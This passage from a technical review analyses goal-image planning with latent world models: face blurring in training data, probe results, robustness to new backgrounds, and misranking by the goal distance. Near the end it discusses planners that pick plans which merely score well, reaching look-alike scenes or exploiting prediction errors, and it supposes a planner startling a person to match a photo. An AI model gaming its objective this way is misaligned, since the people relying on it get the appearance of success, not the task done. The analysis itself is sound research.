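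It is less clear whether the later models were trained on blurred faces. Siméoni and colleagues drew most of DINOv3's training data from a pool of about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. They mention the platform's moderation of harmful content but not any blurring of faces. They used DINOv2's embeddings to sort the images into clusters, then sampled evenly across the clusters. If DINOv2 places a crying face and a calm one close together, this procedure doesn't balance how often each appears. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues combined public video collections, one of which holds 1.4 million hours with minimal filtering, and added ImageNet photographs as clips of 16 identical frames. We can't tell from these sources alone whether the faces were blurred, since the publishers of any one collection could have blurred them before releasing it.

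The effect of blurring faces is known mainly from supervised networks, which learn from labels. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) found faces in 17% of the 1.4 million images in the ImageNet challenge. They trained 15 networks on the original images and again on copies with blurred faces, then tested each network on the kind of images it was trained on. Blurring lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses, by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The loss was much larger for objects that people hold or wear near the face, such as harmonicas (8.9 points) and masks (8.7 points).

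Yang and colleagues then tested whether the networks could still learn to recognise facial attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses, in CelebA, a collection of celebrity headshots. Averaged over eight networks, the score was 53.1 after training on the original pictures, 53.6 after training on blurred ones, and about 45 with no earlier training. Before the test, each network adjusted its weights on 5,000 labelled headshots, and they suggest that the networks may have learned about faces only at that stage. A planner that uses a frozen DINOv2 has no such stage, so the experiment doesn't measure what the planner's encoder would capture about a face in a goal image.

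Blurring lowered performance more in a task about people. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained a network to locate people's joints on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and tested it on unaltered pictures. Blurring the faces in the training pictures lowered its score from 65.2 to 53.5. The score for drawing a box around each person also fell, from 55.7 to 50.3, so the drop was not limited to locating eyes and noses. Hukkelås and Lindseth think the network had learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person. Replacing the faces with computer-generated ones instead of blurring them gave a joint-location score of 60.6, recovering more than half of the loss.

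Blurring faces made no significant difference on two sets of street scenes. Most people in these scenes cover less than 1% of the picture, and the face detector found a face for only 25% of people in one set and 7% in the other, compared with 64% in COCO.

There is less evidence from networks trained without class labels. In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, with and without face blurring. Blurring lowered the average score over a wide range of tasks by 0.3 points with either of the two filters used to select the pictures. However, captions are themselves a form of supervision, and few of those tasks depend on faces. A check on about 3,300 images also found that the face detector missed at least one clearly visible face in roughly a tenth of the images that had any, so a "blurred" collection can still contain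 many sharp faces.

DINO-style training can cause an encoder to lose expressions even when every face is sharp, because blur is one of the edits it applies to images. Two photographs that differ only in the expression on a small face become practically identical when blurred enough. As with greyscale and the red cup, training therefore pushes the encoder towards giving both the same embedding, but does not guarantee it.

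### What probes find about people in frozen encoders

Wei and colleagues also measured what general encoders record about people. They froze each encoder and trained the same kinds of probe on all of them to locate joints, match pictures of the same person, label body parts and clothing, and, for the video models, recognise actions. Sapiens2 is a larger encoder trained only on images of people. Higher is better in every column.

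| Encoder | Joint positions | Same person | Body parts and clothing | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (0.3 billion parameters) | 0.564 | 0.515 | 0.766 | – |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (0.3 billion) | 0.614 | 0.437 | 0.748 | 70.8% |
| Sapiens2 (0.8 billion) | 0.591 | 0.452 | 0.767 | – |
| Human-JEPA (0.3 billion) | 0.620 | 0.464 | 0.739 | 68.2% |

The general encoders do well here. V-JEPA 2.1 beats the specialist at locating joints, and DINOv3 beats every other encoder at recognising individuals. Further training on people raised V-JEPA 2.1's score by 0.006 for joints and 0.027 for identity, but lowered its other two scores. Wei and colleagues mainly criticise image encoders for representing neither motion nor what a person will do next.

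The identity probes were tested under easier conditions than a household robot would face, because each person filled the whole input. Even so, if a probe can locate a person's shoulders and ankles, the embedding almost certainly differs between someone standing and someone lying on the floor. The invented kitchen example assumed that a fallen person adds exactly 0 to the goal distance. That is too pessimistic for encoders like these when the person is large in the picture, though 0 remains plausible for a frown.

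Wei and colleagues found that training by prediction can also destroy this information. When they continued V-JEPA 2.1's training on unfiltered clips, most of which showed people, its score for joints fell from 0.614 to 0.110. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling, and action recognition lost only about four points. They attribute the collapse to the encoder drifting towards features that are easy to predict but less informative. They prevented it by tying part of the training target to a frozen copy of the original encoder and adding still pictures of people. An engineer who adapts an encoder to a new home and monitors only the training loss could likewise end up with an encoder that no longer captures the occupants' posture.

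Information about people can also be lost in the predictor. A probe given only the first half of a clip recognised the action 78.9% of the time from V-JEPA 2.1's encoder alone, but 75.9% of the time when also given the predictor's forecasts. Human-JEPA's predictor made almost no difference (79.9% without it, 80.0% with it). This matters because planning measures the distance between a predicted embedding and the goal, although a robot planner such as V-JEPA 2-AC trains a new predictor.

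None of these studies measured a goal distance, and none of the planning experiments described so far reports how much that distance changes when a person in the scene falls over, turns away or starts to cry. Wei and colleagues probed posture, identity and actions, but not gaze, expression or distress. There is indirect evidence that a change in posture would change the distance by some amount. There is no such evidence for a distressed face across the room, and the arithmetic on pixels suggests that the change would be tiny.

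An encoder that recorded people perfectly would create a different problem. Suppose the goal photograph shows someone standing by the window, and they have since sat down. The goal distance now penalises every plan that leaves them seated, so the plan with the smallest distance may be one that startles them to their feet. The photographer wanted the robot to do no harm, and harm depends on how the person would have been without the robot. The distance to an earlier photograph can't measure that, whatever the encoder keeps.

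## Whether changed lighting, backgrounds and distractors stop an agent reaching its goal

The kitchen in which a lamp outweighed a misplaced cup was a hypothetical example. Several teams have changed the look of simulated scenes between training and use and counted how often a planner still reached its goal. Their results bear on Zhou and colleagues' decision to plan with a frozen DINOv2. If general pretrained features already ignore nuisances such as background colour, a planner can use them as they are, but otherwise someone has to remove the nuisances.

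### A maze with new backgrounds

Toso and colleagues, who dropped the reward from the bisimulation metric, ran the most direct test. In PointMaze, a planner pushes a ball towards the position shown in a goal image. They trained DINO-WM on 2,000 random runs with one background, then tested it on 50 start-goal pairs in each of six visual conditions. The last added coloured dots that drift through the maze without touching the ball.

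They compared two remedies. *Domain randomisation* trains a model on many artificial appearances, so that an unfamiliar one is just another variant. In this case, 40% of the training runs had a random background colour or gradient that stayed fixed throughout the run. The other remedy adds a small trainable network, the *bisimulation encoder*, on top of the frozen image encoder. Toso and colleagues report the losses as percentages, which correspond to these success rates:

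| World model | Familiar | Slight change | Colour gradient | Large colour change | Large colour gradient | Drifting dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DINO-WM, domain randomisation | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Bisimulation encoder on DINOv2 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bisimulation encoder on iBOT | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
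| Bisimulation encoder, image encoder trained from scratch | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Under the large colour gradient, DINO-WM's success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.48, too large a drop to be chance with 50 trials. With the drifting dots it succeeds in 39 trials instead of 40, so this test gives no sign that the dots matter. Under the large colour gradient, domain randomisation scores 0.64 and the bisimulation encoder 0.78. Chance could explain the gap between domain randomisation and either of the other two, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap between plain DINO-WM and the bisimulation encoder. These comparisons account only for chance in the start and goal positions, and a retrained model might score differently.

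Drifting dots lowered success much more in the block-pushing task, Push-T, where Toso and colleagues trained both models on only 1,000 samples instead of the usual 18,500. DINO-WM's success fell from 0.48 to 0.12 with dots and to 0.14 with the large colour change. The bisimulation encoder started lower, at 0.36, but fell only to 0.30 with dots and 0.32 with the colour change. The dots may look like background in the ball task but like something pushable in Push-T, and a predictor trained on little data has had less chance to learn the difference.

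### What the bisimulation encoder removes

The bisimulation encoder shrinks each of DINOv2's 196 patch vectors from 384 numbers to 32. Write $w$ and $w'$ for the shrunken embeddings of two recorded scenes, $a$ and $a'$ for the actions that followed, and $T$ for the predictor. Training adds this term to the ordinary prediction loss:

$$\big(\lVert w-w'\rVert_2-\gamma\,\lVert T(w,a)-T(w',a')\rVert_2\big)^2,\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

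The loss term pulls the encodings of two scenes together when their predicted futures are close. On its own, it would merge scenes with different ball positions as well as scenes with different backgrounds, so training needs another term to keep scenes apart.

The standard version of that other term requires a minimum variance in every direction of the embedding. Toso and colleagues found that the first principal component of DINOv2, SimDINOv2 and iBOT features, the direction with the most variance, mostly encodes the background and the layout of the maze. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), they drop the requirement for that direction only. The encoding of the background can then shrink while the embedding keeps the ball's position.

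The first principal component matters for a goal distance because each component contributes to the average squared distance between two pictures in proportion to its variance. A component that holds most of the variance therefore also accounts for most of that distance. Toso and colleagues illustrate the component with a PointMaze picture, where it describes how the patches differ from one another. Their plot of three ball positions on each of three backgrounds is a better guide to the goal distance. In that plot, DINOv2's embeddings of the same position on different backgrounds lie far apart along the first component. But the nine pictures were chosen to differ in background, so the result might not hold for pictures from one kitchen.

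Exempting the largest direction from the variance rule also makes an assumption about the task. The layout never changes in PointMaze, so an encoder can safely discard information about it, but a robot that moves between houses needs to know where the walls are.

The last row of the table supports this reading. With an image encoder trained from scratch, the same bisimulation objective did badly on new backgrounds, falling to 0.26 under the large colour change. Toso and colleagues used the new backgrounds only at test time, so the bisimulation term presumably never compared one ball position on two backgrounds. Much of the robustness must therefore come from the pretrained features, once the small network has reduced them to 32 numbers per patch. Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because DINOv2's features contain a description of the maze that hardly depends on the background, but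 the plain squared distance over all 384 numbers doesn't isolate it.

### Whether the goal distance or the predictor failed

The planner can fail on a new background for two reasons. DINO-WM's predictor was trained only on the old one, so its forecasts may be wrong. Or the goal picture may still show the old background, in which case the goal distance is measured between scenes that can never match. Toso and colleagues don't say which background the goal pictures had in their experiments. Their theorem about planning costs compares two starting scenes against one fixed goal embedding. This would fit a goal picture with the old background, but it doesn't show that they used one.

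The domain randomisation row gives indirect evidence about whether the goal distance or the predictor caused the failures. DINO-WM's image encoder is frozen, so training on varied backgrounds changes the predictor but not the visual goal distance. Under the milder colour gradient, this training raised success from 0.60 to 0.82, as high as in the familiar scene. The goal distance must therefore already have been good enough to rank plans there, whichever background the goal picture had, and most of the drop in success came from the predictor. The evidence is unclear for the two larger changes, where success with randomisation was 0.68 and 0.64. The large gradient lay outside the range of training backgrounds, so the predictor may still have been at fault.

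A mismatched goal picture can nevertheless do harm, though less simply than one might expect. If the new background adds the same amount to every plan's cost, the ranking of plans doesn't change. The trouble starts when the background moves the embedding partly along a direction that also encodes the ball's position. Suppose moving the ball by one square shifts the embedding by 1 in some direction. The new background shifts it by 10 in total, of which 1 lies in that direction. For a ball that stops $x$ squares from its goal, the squared distance is

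$$(x+1)^2+99.$$

The cost is 100 at the correct position but 99 one square away, at $x=-1$, so the planner stops the ball in the wrong square. The larger part of the shift, which contributes the 99, doesn't affect where the planner stops the ball. If the goal image also shows the new background, the two shifts cancel and the planner stops the ball in the right place, provided the predictor still works with that background.

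### Why colour edits don't prevent this

A new maze background changes the colour of the floor but not the ball. This is more like an unlit lamp, which changes part of the view, than a cloudy day, which changes all of it. DINOv2's training on colour shifts across the whole view therefore doesn't cover it.

Even a strong partial invariance may not be enough, because a background covers so many patches. Suppose that moving the ball changes two patch vectors, the one it left and the one it reached, each by a squared distance of 1, and that a new background changes the other 194. If DINOv2 suppresses nine tenths of the background's effect on each vector, so that each moves by 0.1 instead of 1, the background still adds $194\times0.1^2=1.94$ to the squared distance, about as much as the 2 added by the ball's move. An encoder this sensitive to backgrounds can still pass an image classification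 test, since a photograph of a dog on a pinkish lawn is still much closer to other dogs than to cars.

Colour edits could therefore reduce the unwanted constraints from lighting, but not remove them. The remaining constraints should be worst for changes that cover a large part of the image but not all of it, such as a lamp that lights half the room, or a tablecloth.

### Push-T in other colours, sizes and shapes

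Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) present *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform that can vary one scene factor at a time in many simulated environments. The change stays fixed for a whole trial, so failures don't come from flicker. They used Push-T to test LeWorldModel (LeWM), DINO-WM and PLDM, three world models that plan towards a goal image. PLDM is a JEPA that, like LeWM, learns its encoder from recordings of the environment. The figures are success rates in per cent.

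| Change at test time | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Canvas colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Block colour | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Pusher colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Block size | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Pusher size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Block shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| Pusher shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |

A new canvas colour nearly stops LeWM and PLDM from reaching the goal. Both learned their encoders from recordings with the standard colours. DINO-WM barely reacts to new colours for the block and the pusher, as one would hope from an encoder trained with colour edits, but its success rate was only 20% before any change, so it could not fall much. The size and shape rows are a different kind of test, since a larger or differently shaped block also moves differently when pushed.

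The first row also needs explaining, because the same study reports success rates of 94% for LeWM, 78% for PLDM and 92% for DINO-WM on ordinary Push-T. An earlier version, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), lists the same figures for DINO-WM in altered scenes but compares them with a 94% success rate in unaltered ones, so a new canvas colour appears to cut success to 10%. However, the 94% was for goals taken from expert demonstrations. The same preprint reports that DINO-WM reached only 12% when the goals came from recordings of a randomly moving pusher, with no visual change. Most of the apparent drop therefore need not come from the visual change, and the later baseline of 20% is fairer. A fall from 20% to 10% could be chance if each figure rests on 50 trials, as the even percentages suggest.

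In the platform's other tests, world models tolerated a few distracting squares in the picture, but their success dropped quickly as the number grew. The tests also showed that prediction error was a poor warning sign of failed plans. Over 256 trials in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both LeWM and PLDM.

*MotionJEPA* showed earlier that a textured background can also ruin LeWM when it is present during training. *CF-JEPA* (2026) tries to make LeWM more robust by adding an inverse-dynamics loss and extra latent structure, so that training puts more weight on what the agent controls.

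### Mapping altered pictures back to clean ones

In *Stable Planning through Aligned Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Soltani and Agostinelli (2026) leave the world model unchanged and correct its input. Their agent also pursues a goal image, but it has no graded measure of distance to the goal. The encoder turns each image into a string of bits, and a search looks for a sequence of moves that ends in exactly the goal's string. An unwanted constraint in that string can therefore make the goal unreachable. For example, if a person photographs the goal in a bright room and the room is now dark, one bit that differs because of the lighting is enough to prevent a match, unless the agent can control the lights.

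To prevent this, they randomly alter the clean pictures that trained the world model and train a second network to produce each clean picture's code from its altered version. Rounding then removes any error below 0.5, so an output of 0.8 where the correct bit is 1 becomes exactly 1. Both the start picture and the goal picture pass through this network before the search begins.

The method solved over 89% of Rubik's Cube problems across 16 kinds of alteration, and over 96% of problems in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, across 18. In many cases it also solved a cube from phone photographs, although its training included no real cubes. These are strong results for agents that plan towards a picture, but a short list of facts can fully describe the state of a puzzle, which is not true of a kitchen.

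Soltani and Agostinelli allow an alteration only if it leaves the cost of reaching any goal unchanged. This rule permits a new background behind the cube but not a drastic change to the colours of its stickers. In the kitchen, whether the rule permits dimming the lamp depends on the robot. Dimming is harmless if the robot can't reach the switch and can see well enough in the dark. If it can reach the switch, a goal image with the lamp on may be a request to turn the lamp on, and a network that maps dark kitchens to bright ones would remove that request.

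### Filtering out surprising input

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues) studies agents that pursue a reward, so its results are not direct evidence about goal images. It uses DreamerV3's measure of surprise, which is how much information an observation adds beyond what the model's memory predicted. Surprise rose steadily as the researchers added more noise to the input. When an agent has several sensors, the method searches for the subset that gives the least surprise and ignores the rest. With one camera, the agent rejects any image that the world model reconstructs badly and acts on the predicted state instead.

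In simulated driving and robot navigation, the method kept more of the agent's reward than the alternatives did under faults such as glare, blocked views and delayed images. In the tests with several sensors, at least one always worked. New wallpaper is harder to handle because every camera shows it at every step. A filter that rejected each surprising picture would leave the robot acting on its own forecasts indefinitely. It also would not fix the mismatch between the room and a goal photograph that shows the old wallpaper.

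An agent also can't use surprise to distinguish a fault from an event. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot know which part of its input is noise and which calls for action. A smear on the lens and a child stepping into the road both add information that the memory didn't predict, so a filter set to reject the smear may also reject the child.

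## Whether a feature that can be read from the embedding also counts in the distance

Most evidence about what encoders keep comes from probes, which can amplify a faint signal until it is readable. The goal distance, however, uses each signal at its strength in the embedding.

### A faint feature that a probe reads perfectly

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is the lamp's brightness, with a standard deviation of 1 across scenes. The second is the cup's position, scaled to a standard deviation of 0.01. A linear probe recovers the cup's position exactly by multiplying the second number by 100. Even with noise of standard deviation 0.001 in that number, the probe's $R^2$ is $0.01^2/(0.01^2+0.001^2)\approx0.99$.

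A lamp that differs from the goal by one standard deviation adds 1 to the squared goal distance. A cup one standard deviation out of place adds 0.0001, so it would have to be 100 standard deviations out of place to add as much.

The probe's coefficients reveal the problem even though its accuracy does not. If a probe with coefficients $w$ reads a feature $y$ exactly, so that $y=w\cdot z$ plus a constant, then any change $\Delta y$ moves the embedding by at least

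$$\lVert\Delta z\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{(\Delta y)^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Here $w$ has length 100, so a change of one standard deviation is only guaranteed to add 0.0001. It could add more if changing the feature also moved other parts of the embedding.

If LeWorldModel's regulariser worked perfectly, it would rule out a feature this faint. The embedding would have variance 1 in every direction, so a linear probe that reads a standardised feature exactly would have coefficients of length 1, and changing that feature by one standard deviation would add at least 1 to the squared distance. Other features could still outweigh it. A lamp that affected 20 of the embedding's 192 numbers, each in a different nonlinear way, could add about 20.

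### Comparing the distance with what plans achieve

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, call an embedding *information-sufficient* if probes can read the quantities that matter to the task. *Decision-metric alignment* is a separate property. It requires that, for any two plans $a$ and $a'$, the goal distance $C$ gives the same order as the real cost of the outcome:

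$$C(a)<C(a')\iff C_{\text{real}}(a)<C_{\text{real}}(a').$$

They measured alignment on Push-T, the block-pushing task. For each of 30 start-goal pairs, they drew 64 random action sequences, ran each in both the world model and the simulator, and computed the rank correlation between the two costs (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). They repeated the measurement on plans from the cross-entropy search, including the 30 left after its last round.

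LeWM was compared with two variants. One adds an inverse-dynamics loss. The other, DA-LeWM, also learns to predict the demonstrated action from the current and goal embeddings. Both variants discard the extra networks after training and plan with the ordinary goal distance.

| Model | Probe $R^2$, scene state | Rank agreement, random plans | Rank agreement, finalists | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
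| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| LeWM with inverse dynamics | 0.89 | 0.42 | −0.09 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

These models have nearly the same probe scores, although their success rates span 43 points. Rank agreement explains only part of the difference, since the two variants have nearly the same agreement but their success rates differ by 29 points. Much of the gap also comes from how fast the models learn. The models in the table were trained for one pass through the data. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7% and LeWM reached 96%. Each model had a single training run.

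Agreement among the finalists is close to zero for every model, and a result that Wang and colleagues prove suggests why. Suppose the encoder turns a real difference of size $d$ into an embedding difference between $\mu d$ and $Ld$, and the prediction error is at most $\varepsilon$. A plan with real cost $c$ is certain to rank ahead of a plan with real cost $c'$ if

$$\mu c' > Lc+2\varepsilon.$$

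If $L=3\mu$ and the predictions are perfect, a plan is certain to rank behind another only if it is more than three times as bad. Random plans often differ by that much, but the final candidates in a search tend to be similar. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same misranking among the few futures considered for execution, and addresses it by training on the outcomes of executed candidates, so that the model learns which ones turned out better.

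The measurement also depends on how the researchers define the real cost, including how much weight they give each variable. Wang and colleagues used the plain distance over seven simulator values: the pusher's position and velocity, and the block's position and angle. If the angle is in radians, as their success rule suggests, a block turned by the full tolerance of 20° adds about 0.12 to the squared cost, while a position error at its tolerance adds 400. An encoder that weighed the block's rotation sensibly could therefore score worse on this measurement.

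### Wrong weights and wrong routes

A goal distance can misrank plans because it weighs the wrong features or misestimates how far a state is from the goal along a route the agent can take. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, call the first failure *focus* and the second *range*, and test them separately.

To measure focus, they used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and a world model that Terver and colleagues had built on frozen DINOv2 features. They placed the arm and the object independently, in 30 arrangements per task. Across nine tasks, moving only the hand by 5 cm changed the distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object off target by the task's success tolerance. The object's position therefore had little weight in the distance, even though a linear readout of the same features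 located the object to within 0.14 to 0.77 times that tolerance.

The exact ratios depend on comparing 5 cm of hand movement with a tolerance chosen by the benchmark's designers, but the bias still has practical consequences. When Sakib and colleagues replaced the predictor with the real simulator, which made forecasts exact, the planner solved none of 72 episodes in which it had to move an object. The patches showing the robot filled about half the picture and accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance between start and goal frames.

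Other encoders had a similar bias. The ratio ranged from 6.3 to 35 for raw pixels and from roughly 2 to 14 for DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2. CLIP was neutral on one task, and its ratio ranged from 1.9 to 16 on the other eight. In the kitchen, a robot arm visible in the goal photograph would be a strong unwanted constraint. Taking the photograph without the robot wouldn't help, because the distance would then penalise any plan that left the arm in view.

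Sakib and colleagues took recorded states at different distances from a goal and checked how often the distance was smaller for the neighbouring state that was really closer. In a maze, LeWM's distance was right 99% of the time one step (five actions) from the goal and 59% of the time six steps away, when guessing would score 50%. Raw pixels and V-JEPA 2 lost accuracy in much the same way, so changing the encoder is unlikely to help.

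*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tests a planner without an encoder. The planner used the real simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. Looking five steps ahead, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. So a planner can fail because the target is too far away, even with perfect information and the right features.

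A nearer target can work around both failures. When Sakib and colleagues kept the same distance function but aimed at the demonstration frame 20 steps ahead, the planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes. Matching the arm's recorded poses moved the object as it had moved in the recording. The distance still weighted the arm heavily, but that now helped the planner. A nearer target wouldn't remove the unwanted constraint from a lamp, which would look the same in every frame of the demonstration.

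### An adapter for the goal distance

The adapter that Mylonas and Spyropoulos fitted to frozen I-JEPA features mainly addresses range. It is a small network $A$ that transforms each patch vector of the predicted and goal embeddings before the planner compares them. At first it leaves the vectors unchanged, so planning starts from the ordinary distance. Training uses pairs of observations from runs that reached the goal, on the assumption that the later observation $l$ is usually closer to it than the earlier observation $e$. With $c_A$ for the adapted distance to the goal and $m$ for a margin, the loss is

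$$\max\{0,\ m+c_A(l)-c_A(e)\}.$$

The first runs start near the goal, where the raw distance is reliable, and later runs start progressively farther away. Failed runs also supply some pairs, ordered by how close they came to successful routes. Like the value-based distances learned from time to the goal, the adapter needs no map of the maze.

In 50 matched trials per environment, success rose from 54% to 98% with two rooms and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. Mylonas and Spyropoulos then moved the wall and doorway to places absent from the adapter's training data. They compared pairs of ball positions to see which was closer to the goal. The raw distance gave the same answer as the shortest legal route for 71.9% of pairs, and the adapted distance did for 85.8%. For positions across the wall from the goal, agreement rose from 48.5%, about chance, to 77.1%.

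These scenes contain little besides a ball, a goal and walls, so the results hardly test focus. The loss also does little to make the adapter discard a lamp. If the lamp stays in the same state throughout a run and moves the embedding in a separate direction, it adds the same amount to $c_A(l)$ and $c_A(e)$, and these contributions cancel.

### Training on what decides success

Hara and Suzuki work on the contents of the embedding instead. Their loss asks a linear layer $W$ to read the quantities in the task's success rule, such as the position of the robot's hand, from both the encoder's output and the predictor's:

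$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wz_t-y_t\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\hat z_t-y_t\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $y_t$ holds the true values, $d$ is how many there are and $\lambda$ is the weight of the loss. They discard $W$ after training, so planning is unchanged. In the cube-stacking task, the median error in reading the hand's position from LeWM fell from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm, well inside the 2 cm tolerance.

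Success rose by less than that suggests. Over 2,000 matched trials per task, the best version gained between 3.4 and 5.05 percentage points on four manipulation tasks. Hara and Suzuki point out that the loss rewards making a quantity readable from the embedding but does not control how much that quantity changes the distance. The stacking results, split into trials that only required moving the hand and trials that also required moving a cube, fit that warning.

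| Quantities trained on | Hand-only trials | Trials that move a cube | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 44.8% | 16.1% | 30.1% |
| Hand (change in points) | +5.9 | −8.2 | −1.3 |
| Cubes (change in points) | −7.9 | +6.8 | −0.4 |
| Both (change in points) | +9.1 | +1.2 | +5.05 |

Training on one quantity helped the trials that tested it and hurt the others, as one would expect if the loss made that quantity count more in the distance and the other relatively less. Poorer readability can't explain the damage, because when Hara and Suzuki trained on the cubes, success on the hand-only trials fell even though the error in reading the hand's position from the predicted final embedding also fell, from 1.47 cm to 1.13 cm. They leave the mechanism open, and on a coffee-machine task, training on the object helped the hand-only trials too.

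Better ranking didn't guarantee a higher success rate. Hara and Suzuki mixed each demonstrated action sequence with 63 noisy copies and counted how often the goal distance placed the original in the top five. The top-five rate rose from 50% without the loss to 85% with a strong loss on the hand alone, but that version's overall success rate fell by 1.3 points.

Too little weight on the hand in the distance does not fully explain the results with a frozen V-JEPA 2. Training its predictor on the hand's position reduced the readout error from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, but success on the stacking task fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Hara and Suzuki tried dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, and then measuring the distance along the directions the linear layer uses to read out the hand's position. Neither change restored success, though the second should have helped if too little weight on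 the hand had been the only fault.

Success rules can also weight features unevenly. Push-T's rule combines the pusher's and the block's position errors into one distance, and in the median trial the pusher's error accounted for 86% of the squared distance. A planner that concentrates on the pusher can therefore score well.

### DINO against V-JEPA, and squared against absolute differences

Terver and colleagues trained a predictor on each of four encoders of the same size (DINOv2, DINOv3, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2) and compared their planning success. The DINO encoders did clearly better than the V-JEPA encoders. DINOv3 clearly beat DINOv2 only on photorealistic scenes, and it did worse on two simple navigation tasks. They suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply than V-JEPA, so a moving object changes only a few patches and the predictor can learn its motion more easily. This explanation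 concerns prediction, and they did not measure how much an object counts in the distance.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested five frozen encoders, including the newer V-JEPA 2.1, and found no such clear order. They checked whether an expert's next actions scored better on the goal distance than alternatives did. DINOv2 did best with a five-step forecast and random alternatives, but came fourth when the alternatives were slightly altered expert actions and the forecast extended to the target. V-JEPA 2.1 was among the best two in both tests and in actual planning. Terver and colleagues' finding that DINO plans better than V-JEPA therefore applies to the models and tasks they used, but may not hold for V-JEPA 2.1.

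Implementation details can also distort such comparisons. Terver and colleagues found a bug in V-JEPA 2-AC's training loss. On their robot recordings, the public model scored much lower than the version they retrained after fixing the bug.

They also found that planning with squared differences consistently beat planning with absolute differences, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic on the lamp and the cup. But they trained their predictors on squared error, so the match between training and planning could explain the result equally well. Alrasheed and colleagues normally used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings. Switching to Euclidean distance did not extend the range over which the distance ranked actions reliably. Neither comparison tested whether changing the formula corrects the weight on the robot's arm.

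### Choosing an encoder by its probe scores

Probe scores are most useful for rejecting encoders that don't record the cup precisely enough for the task. Wang and colleagues' version of LeWM without its regulariser is an extreme case. Probes failed on it, its goal distance was almost the same for every plan, and it succeeded in 2% of trials.

Among encoders that pass, a higher probe score is a poor reason to prefer one. If a task allows 2 cm of error, an encoder that locates the cup to within 1 cm but whose embedding barely changes when the cup moves will plan worse than one that locates it to within 1.5 cm and whose embedding changes a lot. Publishing the length of the probe's coefficients alongside its accuracy would expose some of these cases without extra work. The coefficients should be compared with those for other features of the same encoder, because an embedding's overall scale affects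 them but not the choice of plan. They give only a minimum for how much a feature counts in the distance, and a lamp that lights every patch can count far more than its coefficients suggest.

A good probe score means that the embedding contains information a planner can use. An engineer can add a term to the planner's objective that reads the cup's position directly, or give the probe's direction more weight in the distance, though the V-JEPA 2 result shows that reweighting can fail.

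## Whether planners find scenes that only look like the goal

Better weights make the goal distance a better score, but the planner still picks the plan that scores best. A plan can score well without reaching the goal in two ways. It can lead to a *look-alike scene*, a real scene that the encoder places close to the goal photograph although the two differ in something the encoder ignores or barely encodes. Or it can depend on a *false forecast*, where the predictor outputs an embedding close to the goal embedding but the actions lead somewhere else when the robot carries them out.

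To tell these apart, someone has to carry out the plan and encode the final camera image. Write $C_{\text{real}}(a)$ for the distance from that image's embedding to the goal embedding. The planner's score for a plan $a$ is then

$$C(a)=C_{\text{real}}(a)+\varepsilon(a),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the prediction error. In a look-alike scene, $C_{\text{real}}$ is low although the task has failed. In a false forecast, $C_{\text{real}}$ is high and a large negative error hides it.

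### Why a longer search can pick a worse plan

Suppose all candidate plans are equally good and each score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of 10 plans then looks 1.54 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 1,000 looks 3.24 better. DINO-WM's planner simulates 9,000 futures before acting, and the best of 9,000 independent plans would look about 3.8 better. Decision analysts call this overestimate the *optimizer's curse*.

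If the plans differ in quality, some of the apparent gain is real. Suppose real costs and prediction errors are independent and Gaussian, with variances $s^2$ and $\sigma^2$. When one plan's predicted cost is 1 lower than another's, its real cost is lower by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ on average, which is half if $s=\sigma$ and a tenth if $s=\sigma/3$. As a search narrows in on similar plans, $s$ shrinks, so its choices depend more on prediction error.

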